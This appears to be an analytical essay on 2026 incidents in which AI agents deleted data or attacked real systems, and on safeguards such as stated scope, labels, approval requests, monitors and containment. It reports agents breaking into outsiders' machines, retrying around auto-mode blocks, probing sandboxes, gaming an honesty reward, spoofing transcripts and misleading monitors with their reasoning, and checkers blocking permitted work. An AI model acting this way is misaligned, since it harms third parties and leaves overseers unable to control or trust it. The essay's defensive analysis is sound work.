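Checking the result of a deletion afterward is too late, so the agent has to check its target beforehand. Whether that check can work depends on how the agent identifies the target. Althoubi (2026) measured this for code edits in *Look Before You Leap*. If an agent asks an editing tool to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file, but someone has added a line near the top since the agent read it, the tool will overwrite the wrong lines and report success. A shift of one line silently corrupted 99.1% of files. When the agent instead quoted the code it wanted to replace,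 and the tool refused any unclear match, the edit either worked or failed with an error.

Identifying a target by name is a weaker safeguard than quoting it. Edits that identified a function by name changed the wrong one 12.7% of the time, even when the file had not changed, because some files contained several functions with the same name. Claude Opus 4.7 made a similar mistake when it attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target.

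The same principle could protect a storage volume. The agent would send a deletion command with a condition attached, such as "only if this volume is a test copy and has had no customer traffic this week", and the storage system would reject the command if the condition was false. The agent could also do a dry run, which shows what a command would change without carrying it out, and compare the result with what it intended. A dry run of the Gemini CLI agent's move command, for example, would ideally have shown that every file was about to take the same name. The state can change between the dry run and the real command, so a condition that the system checks at the moment of deletion is safer.

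These checks take little computing time. Althoubi's checker for shell commands typically took 2.55 milliseconds and caught 95.8% of invalid commands. It also flagged 10% of valid ones, or 7% when it gave no verdict on the most ambiguous options. But it checks only whether a command is valid, so a correctly typed command to delete the wrong volume would pass.

The system can catch that error only if a label distinguishes test volumes from production ones. In the earlier example, one volume in ten was production, and one production volume in five carried a "staging" label by mistake. A single "staging" label would justify deletion only if that error rate were below about one in 117. People who type labels by hand may make more errors than that. A platform could get closer to that rate by treating every volume as production unless the software that created it marked it as a test copy. Most labelling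 errors would then stop an agent from deleting a volume that was safe to delete.

Labels should also be explicit. In Anthropic's reruns of the PyPI attack, Mythos 5 carried on despite hints that its target was real, but telling it so plainly stopped it from uploading its package by the original route.

Agents sometimes rely on notes and settings saved from earlier work. *StateWise* (2026) tested coding agents whose saved records were out of date or wrong. Its method checks the record behind a planned action and corrects it, because if the action were only blocked, the agent could rely on the same wrong record again. Agents handled 93.3% of 150 cases correctly with this method and 38.7% without it. The method might have helped in the July 2026 deletion where a project's settings listed the live database as the test database.

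### Stating the scope

An agent can identify a system correctly and still be wrong about whether it is allowed to act on that system. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) calls an instruction underspecified if it leaves the correct operation, object or scope unstated. For example, "Clean up the old test results" might mean the user's own results or everyone's.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2026) examines what happens when another AI system has to approve the agent's guess. Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code each have a permission checker, usually a second language model, that approves or blocks the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to. The researchers recorded the agents' actions on 128 operations tasks, then had the checkers judge the same actions again after adding to each request one statement of what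 the agent was allowed to do. The statement might say, for instance, that the agent could delete only files that belonged to a certain person and project.

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With scope stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | With scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
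| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Using a more capable model as the checker did not make up for the lack of a stated scope. In Codex and Qwen Code, the stronger checker approved slightly more out-of-scope actions. In Claude Code, it approved almost none, but only because it refused to judge many requests, and Claude Code blocks requests when that happens.

The experiment also shows the difference between having a false belief about the world and misunderstanding what the user permits. When a range of models saw only the original requests, without a rule about colleagues' files, adding the outputs of the agent's tools didn't reduce wrong approvals, which went from 58% to 62%. Knowing that a file belongs to a colleague doesn't help if nobody has said that colleagues' files are off limits. Once the models had the rule, the same outputs cut wrong approvals from 9% to 2%. The effect was largest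 for commands that cancelled a job by its number. Models that knew the rule approved 60% of the wrong cancellations when they couldn't see who owned the job, and 4% when they could.

Telling the agents themselves the scope worked even better. In 384 reruns, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. Claude Code left the system in the correct final state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%, and Codex in 99%, up from 34%.

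Yang and colleagues wrote their statements from the benchmark's answer key, so the statements were always complete and correct. A real user would have to work out the scope in advance or answer the agent's questions about it, and the study didn't measure how often agents would need to ask. A partial explanation may not be enough. In another experiment, which Yang and colleagues cite, agents received only an explanation of the terms for different environments and still chose wrong targets in 40–49% of the runs in which they changed anything.

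In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code on paired scenarios, with and without a statement in the prompt of what the user had consented to. It never overstepped with the statement, but did so in 17.1% of scenarios without it. The researchers suspect, however, that an agent given such a statement checks its actions against the text and stops working out the boundaries for itself. It may then fail to avoid a danger that the text leaves out. In one scenario, a user asked for a folder to be tidied, and three of four coding agents deleted the only copy of the company's production credentials. Few users would think to forbid that, so it is safer to list what the agent may touch than what it may not.

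### Repeating the scope

A statement at the start of a task may have little influence hours later. Anthropic added a reminder of scope to its replays of the PyPI attack, but the reminder lost much of its effect on Mythos 5 within a few turns.

| Turns the model took between the reminder and the harmful action | Replays in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
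| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder didn't mention whether the internet was real, so the model could obey it while still believing it was in a simulation. This makes the reminder useful when the overseer doesn't know what the agent believes. The rapid decline suggests that software should insert the reminder automatically just before a risky step, such as publishing a package or logging in to a new machine. That would add only a sentence or two for the model to read each time. However, Anthropic tested a single reminder, and a model that has already read a hundred may respond differently.

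In its July report, Anthropic thought Claude would probably not have accessed the internet if the prompt had clearly specified which systems were in scope. Its later experiments make this doubtful for Mythos 5, which still did severe harm in most runs of a replica with a stated scope.

### Letting the agent stop

In that replica, the only solution was outside the permitted scope. An agent must then fail, break a rule or persuade itself that the rule doesn't apply. Evaluators can avoid creating such tasks by accident if they first solve each task the intended way. UK AISI is adding such checks because its own tests contained faulty instructions. The checks won't prevent every case, since some agents also overstepped when their instructions were correct.

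A check before the task begins is also not enough if the task can become impossible later, as the research model's task did when its target shut down. In the replays where the model could quit without penalty, the instructions let it end the task with a command if it believed that a fault in its environment had made the task impossible and gave a valid justification. It always quit within four turns of losing its target, but it quit only 40% of the time within ten turns of deliberating about whether the internet was real.

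The first result is some of the best evidence that a simple change of wording can prevent an attack. Given an acceptable way to fail, the model could end the task without assuming that strangers' machines were part of the exercise. The second result suggests that the offer works less well after a model has started looking for ways to continue, though some of the remaining 60% might have quit if the replays had been longer.

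Developers should test the agent's way of quitting a task as carefully as the task itself, because the early version of Opus 4.6 broke into someone else's machine after its abort command failed.

Making it easy to quit could also encourage an agent to give up too soon. In 18.6% of the training episodes where Anthropic found Mythos 5 reasoning towards a convenient conclusion, the model invented an excuse to quit. This is a good reason to ask agents to justify quitting and to check their justifications. For most tasks, though, an unnecessary halt does far less harm than an attack on a stranger.

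### Asking for approval

Coding agents offer several approval modes, from asking the user to confirm every action to full autonomy. Qu and colleagues found that OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2–4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4–27.7% for three more permissive products. The products differ in other ways, but the gap remained when they used the same model.

An approval request is much less useful if it shows only the command. "Delete volume 83" looks the same whether the volume is a test copy or the company's live data. In a better request, the agent would say that it takes volume 83 for a test copy because the name contains "staging", that it hasn't checked for customer traffic, and that the deletion is permanent. The person can then check whether the volume really is a test copy. Leveson similarly recommends that engineers at industrial plants record the assumptions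 behind a safe design and watch for changes that undermine them. Under this practice, a new catalyst recipe at Moerdijk would have triggered a new test.

The request should also make the agent state the source of its assumption. In one reply to Anthropic's researchers, Opus 4.7 put the probability that it was authorised at 95%, because it considered taking part in the exercise sufficient authorisation. It dropped this claim whenever they asked who had authorised it. Even if it was only agreeing with a pointed question, a form with a blank for "who gave permission?" would have shown that nobody had.

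A person who gets many approval requests, most of them false alarms, may soon approve them all without reading. Suppose that 1% of an agent's commands are invalid, and that a checker as accurate as Althoubi's refers every suspicious one to a person. Out of 1,000 commands, it will flag about 10 invalid ones and 99 valid ones, so about nine in ten alarms will be false. Althoubi suggests blocking only commands that are certain to be invalid, which caught half of all errors with no false alarms, and warning the agent about other suspicious ones. People would then have more attention for the few actions that can't be undone.

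Automated approval avoids lapses caused by boredom, but the approver can apply the wrong standard. Even when the scope was stated, Codex's checker approved 16 of 30 actions that it had itself rated as poorly authorised and medium-risk. In 15 of the 16, its explanation described the action as small, limited or reversible.

### When the approver shares the mistake

At Moerdijk, the designers and operators all believed that the catalyst was harmless, so a second opinion from any of them would not have helped. The same problem arose in the Claude incidents, where neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the exercises were connected to the internet. If Mythos 5 had asked either company whether its surroundings were simulated, the company would probably have said yes. A request that described what Mythos 5 was about to do might have worked better, because someone might have wondered why a sealed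 exercise needed a working phone number.

An approver can also pick up a false belief from the agent. When Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the record of the PyPI attack, the system flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning had led it to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, the commands and their results. But the same system would also have caught the research model's attack, and Anthropic thinks this is probably only because the model had written about the harm it noticed. An overseer could therefore review each action twice, with and without the agent's explanation, and investigate any action on which the two reviews differ.

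None of this helps much if the agent misreads accurate information, as Mythos 5 did during the PyPI attack. A clearer label might have been harder to explain away. But a "production" label protects data more reliably when the storage system blocks the deletion than when the agent has to interpret the label correctly.

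## What should oversight do when goals may be at fault or the cause is unknown?

An overseer should first limit what the agent can do, then look for the cause before deciding whether to retrain the model or redeploy it. The main remedies for mistaken beliefs are clear labels and a stated scope, which help only if the agent would behave better with better information.

### What changes when goals are suspect

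Suppose a hosting company puts an unmistakable "production" label on every live volume. The label would stop an agent that had deleted production data because it mistook the volume for a test copy, but an agent that gives the data no weight would read the label and delete the volume anyway. Mythos 5 looked like the second agent in UK AISI's reruns, where correcting its mistaken belief about the developer did not stop its attacks.

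The agent's own account also becomes weaker evidence. The research model that Anthropic questioned promised not to attack any target it knew to be real, but then nearly always continued its task. It usually either argued that its targets were simulated or narrowed what it would do. The promise may have been sincere, but it protected nobody because the model itself decided whether a target counted as real.

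Even the record of what an agent did may be unreliable. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. Investigators should therefore compare a transcript with logs the agent can't edit, such as those of the systems it connected to.

If the goal is at fault, the developer has to change the model, restrict it or withdraw it. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that didn't mention a reviewer. It was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic went back to an earlier copy, discarding three days of training, and changed the training tasks. In April it froze all changes to these tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults such as rewarding cheating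 or being impossible to complete properly.

Anthropic deliberately trained a model to cheat by having it practise on 80 real flawed tasks. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The experiment concentrated the flawed tasks, so it doesn't show how much damage the remaining ones do in ordinary training. Anthropic says only that those tasks may have contributed to the 2026 incidents.

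Checking that retraining has worked is harder than checking a label. A retrained model may behave well in tests because it detects cues that it is being tested. Training can also remove the visible sign of a fault without fixing the fault. If a developer penalised a model for writing "this is only a simulation", the model might stop writing it but still act as though it were in a simulation. For this reason, Anthropic tries not to train on the chain of thought, but it found that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its runs.

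Barring a model from one kind of work is effective only if the fault is confined to that work. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in the break-ins is unlikely to appear in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to conduct a cyberattack. Its own tests give some reason to doubt this. They simulated jobs in software engineering, data work and server operations that a model couldn't finish without probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The rates in daily use should be far lower, because most real jobs can be finished without crossing a boundary, but keeping Mythos 5 away from security work would not have removed the fault.

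Withdrawing a model can also make evidence inaccessible, as it did for METR in the Hugging Face inquiry. A developer can take a model out of service and still keep a working copy for investigators.

### How monitors fared on the Claude incidents

Anthropic later ran several of its monitors on the records of three of the break-ins. One was an offline monitor, a prompted Claude Opus 4.8 followed by a filter, which reviews records after the fact. Another was the classifier behind "auto mode" in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This classifier checks each proposed action before it runs and gives the agent a reason if it blocks the action. Anthropic also tried the cyber classifiers that it uses to prevent people from misusing its released models for hacking.

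| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, with the agent's reasoning | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% during the attack | Caught, because the model wrote about the harm |
| Offline, without the reasoning | About 50% | Not reported | Nothing flagged in commands or results |
| Auto mode | 66% blocked | 55% blocked | 7% blocked |
| Cyber classifiers, actions only | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% of turns |

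The cyber classifiers' consistent results are less useful than they look, because the exercise had the agents hacking from the start. The classifiers reacted within the first 7,000 tokens of the instructions and flagged many actions before any agent had reached the public internet. Evaluators leave these classifiers off in security tests, where they would stop permitted attacks as well as forbidden ones.

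Auto mode had the opposite problem with the research model. That attack looked much like a normal capture-the-flag exercise, and Anthropic had told the classifier not to block intended activity of that kind.

An agent that keeps trying may get through even if oversight blocks most of its attempts. If auto mode stopped each attempt at a harmful step 66% of the time, and the attempts were independent, an agent that tried five times would get through at least once with probability 1 − 0.66⁵, or about 87%. The real attempts weren't independent. Mythos 5 often tried to get around a block, but its changes were fairly simple and auto mode blocked it again. Claude Code also asks the user what to do after three refusals in a row, so Anthropic expects the attack would have failed.

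An agent's response to being blocked is a clue to the cause. A refusal with a reason gives the agent new information, so an agent that was merely mistaken should stop or ask. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company and went back to gathering information, and the research model seldom tried to continue. Mythos 5's persistence is therefore some evidence that its goals were at fault, though it may have thought the blocks were part of the exercise, and Anthropic ran only a limited number of these tests.

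The offline monitor failed on Mythos 5 because it accepted the model's description of its environment. A monitor has to determine whether the registry is real to judge whether an upload is harmful. The agent's reasoning can mislead a language model that reads it on this point, whether the agent is honestly mistaken, has talked itself into a false belief, or is lying.

Hiding all reasoning from monitors would fix this case but cause them to miss others. The monitor found nothing to flag in the research model's commands and their results, possibly because they don't show that anyone was harmed. Investigators would also lose much of their evidence about causes.

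Reviewing each action with and without the agent's reasoning keeps this evidence, though it takes about twice as much review. It also helps to ask the monitor a question whose answer doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs. At the end of August, Anthropic asked outside evaluators to give their monitors the scope of each exercise and to end any run that goes beyond it. A monitor that knows the scope can check an address against a list without deciding whether the machine at that address is real.

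### Safeguards that work whatever the cause

Some safeguards limit the damage an agent can do, regardless of its beliefs or goals. Others inform the agent or change it, so how well they work depends on whether its beliefs or its goals were at fault.

| Safeguard | If the agent has a false belief | If its goal is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | It can't reach outsiders by accident | It can't reach them on purpose, unless it finds a way out |
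| Narrow permissions | A wrong guess affects little | There is less for it to misuse |
| Delayed deletion and separate backups | The owner can undo the error | The owner can undo the damage, unless the agent can reach the backups |
| Live blocking | The action fails, and the agent may learn why | The action fails, but the agent may try another route |
| Clearer labels | The agent corrects its belief | Little or no effect |
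| Retraining to accept failure | Little effect on an honest error | May remove the cause |

Anthropic has introduced several safeguards like those in the first four rows. Its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, and fewer people and programs have permanent access to sensitive systems. In its evaluations, a classifier checks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic uses a modified version of the classifier during training to avoid rewarding a model for learning to evade it.

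The company also asks outside evaluators to test each sandbox by having the model try to break out under close supervision. The model has no internet access during this test and must stop and report if it succeeds.

Under one of Anthropic's new rules, evaluators should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone misconfigures the exercise and the agent can reach the internet, the second sentence is false, and trusting it gives the agent a reason to think that any internet it finds is simulated. The first sentence still applies in that case. An agent that doesn't follow instructions will ignore either wording, so this safeguard still depends partly on the agent's goals.

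Reversibility affects which safeguards are useful. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes reversible threats from irreversible ones, and monitoring after the fact from blocking. A review the next morning is good enough if an agent deletes a file that the owner can restore, but too late if it publishes a password.

There is a good case for relying mainly on safeguards that don't require a diagnosis. Diagnosis is slow, and even those best placed to do it get it wrong. Anthropic had the models, the full records and its own researchers, yet it took a month to add the models' behaviour to its explanation of the break-ins and nearly six weeks to publish the evidence. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. Working isolation would have prevented all four attacks without anyone knowing what the agents believed. Even a small business that rents a model and can't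 run any of Anthropic's experiments can restrict an access token.

The reply is that barriers fail, and how they fail depends on the cause. A mistaken agent may go through a gap it comes across, while an agent set on its task will look for gaps, as OpenAI's agents did. An overseer therefore needs some idea of the agent's goals to know how strong a barrier has to be. Some work also requires wide access, as UK AISI's tests did.

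Anthropic acknowledges that containment and monitoring don't address why a model acted as it did. Without knowing the cause, the developer can't tell which training tasks to change and may train the same fault into the next model. It also can't tell whether the current model is safe to use where these barriers are weaker. Containment should come first because it works immediately, but the developer should then look for the cause before deciding whether to release the model again.

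### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

Suppose an agent has attacked an outside company, and the agent's developer must choose a response. The developer can fix only the information, by stating the scope and labelling systems clearly. The loss is then 1 if a false belief caused the attack, and 50 if the agent's goal did, because the agent will do further harm. Or the developer can treat the goal as suspect, and restrict and retrain the model as well as fixing the information. The loss is then 10 in either case.

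If g is the probability that the goal was at fault, the expected cost of fixing only the information is

(1 − g) × 1 + g × 50 = 1 + 49g

This exceeds 10 when g is above 9/49, or about 18%. The developer should therefore treat the goal as suspect even if the developer thinks a false belief is four times as likely as a bad goal.

The threshold depends heavily on how much harm an uncorrected goal could do.

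| Cost of leaving a bad goal in place | Chance of a goal fault above which retraining is cheaper |
|---|---|
| 15 | 64% |
| 50 | 18% |
| 500 | 1.8% |

If isolation and backups reduce that loss from 50 to 15, the developer can reasonably wait for stronger evidence before retraining. If the agent can do something irreversible, a small suspicion is enough to justify retraining. The figures are invented, and the example leaves out agents with both mistaken beliefs and bad goals, such as Mythos 5, for which the developer has to apply both remedies.

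In the same example, suppose g is 30%, so that without further evidence the developer would treat the goal as suspect, at a loss of 10. A perfect investigation would reduce the average loss to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7, so it would be worth up to 6.3. An investigation that gets each kind of case wrong 20% of the time would reduce the average loss only to 7.4.

If the investigator leans towards the innocent explanation and misses 40% of goal faults instead of 20%, the average loss rises to 9.8, which is barely lower than without an investigation.

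### Who makes the diagnosis

The developer usually judges whether a false belief or a bad goal was at fault, and it has more to lose if the goal was. A false belief about the environment may require changing the configuration, while a bad goal may mean retraining the model or withdrawing a product. Anthropic attributes its first account of the break-ins to a hurried analysis, and nothing published shows that this incentive influenced it. But the same pressure exists in routine work. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, which kept those tasks in training for longer. Other parties can have the opposite bias. For example, a firm that misconfigured an exercise looks better if the model is blamed.

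Outside investigators can correct for this if they see enough and can publish what they find. Anthropic has quickly changed its terms for them. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed part of the company's August risk report for METR, Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, though it did neither. In October it began giving METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company wants evaluators to see it and publish their reasoned conclusions rather than the information itself.

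Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic can't veto what the six METR evaluators publish. The company can still demand redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Redactions could make it especially hard for readers to judge a diagnosis of why an agent caused harm. In its November assessment of Anthropic's research, METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. But METR wrote that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations. Deciding whether an agent was mistaken or reckless depends on how the evidence is interpreted, and readers can't judge that interpretation from the conclusion alone.

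Some critics doubt that these evaluators are independent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

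METR says that it runs on donations and discloses any conflicts of interest it can't resolve, though AI companies give it free access to their models. This largely answers the worry about money but not the one about authority, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, whereas a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave. Withdrawing access would hurt Anthropic's reputation, but that is a weaker protection than a legal right, and it would be weakest when METR's findings were most damaging.

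Access isn't enough either. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stresses expertise and repeatable tests. To repeat a test after an incident, a second team needs the full record and a copy of the model, so it can rerun the decisive step and see whether it gets the same answer.

### Liability and reporting

Legal rules could reduce a developer's incentive to prefer one diagnosis by imposing the same duties whether the cause was a mistaken belief or a bad goal. The main US proposals seem to lean toward this approach. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the news site Transformer, reports that members of Congress have proposed three major plans to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which is law. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

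On that description, liability wouldn't depend on whether the agent had a false belief or a bad goal. Anthropic intended neither Opus 4.7's attack on a company that it thought had agreed to take part nor Mythos 5's attack on PyPI. The final wording could change this, for example by excusing harm that a developer couldn't reasonably have foreseen. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, which would give those evaluators the authority that METR lacks.

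The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. It defines these by their results, such as a death, serious damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, including harm that an AI system causes indirectly. Developers must therefore report such an incident whatever the agent's beliefs and goals were. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers asks for an analysis of the root cause, so beliefs and goals can affect what goes in the report. Providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk must also inform the authorities before altering a system in ways that could affect a later inquiry into causes.

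A duty based on results can miss a serious fault that happened to do little damage. A failed attempt like the one Mythos 5 made on the developer in UK AISI's test might not count as a serious incident under the Act. Yet that attempt was better evidence about a model's goals than many deletions that destroyed a company's data.
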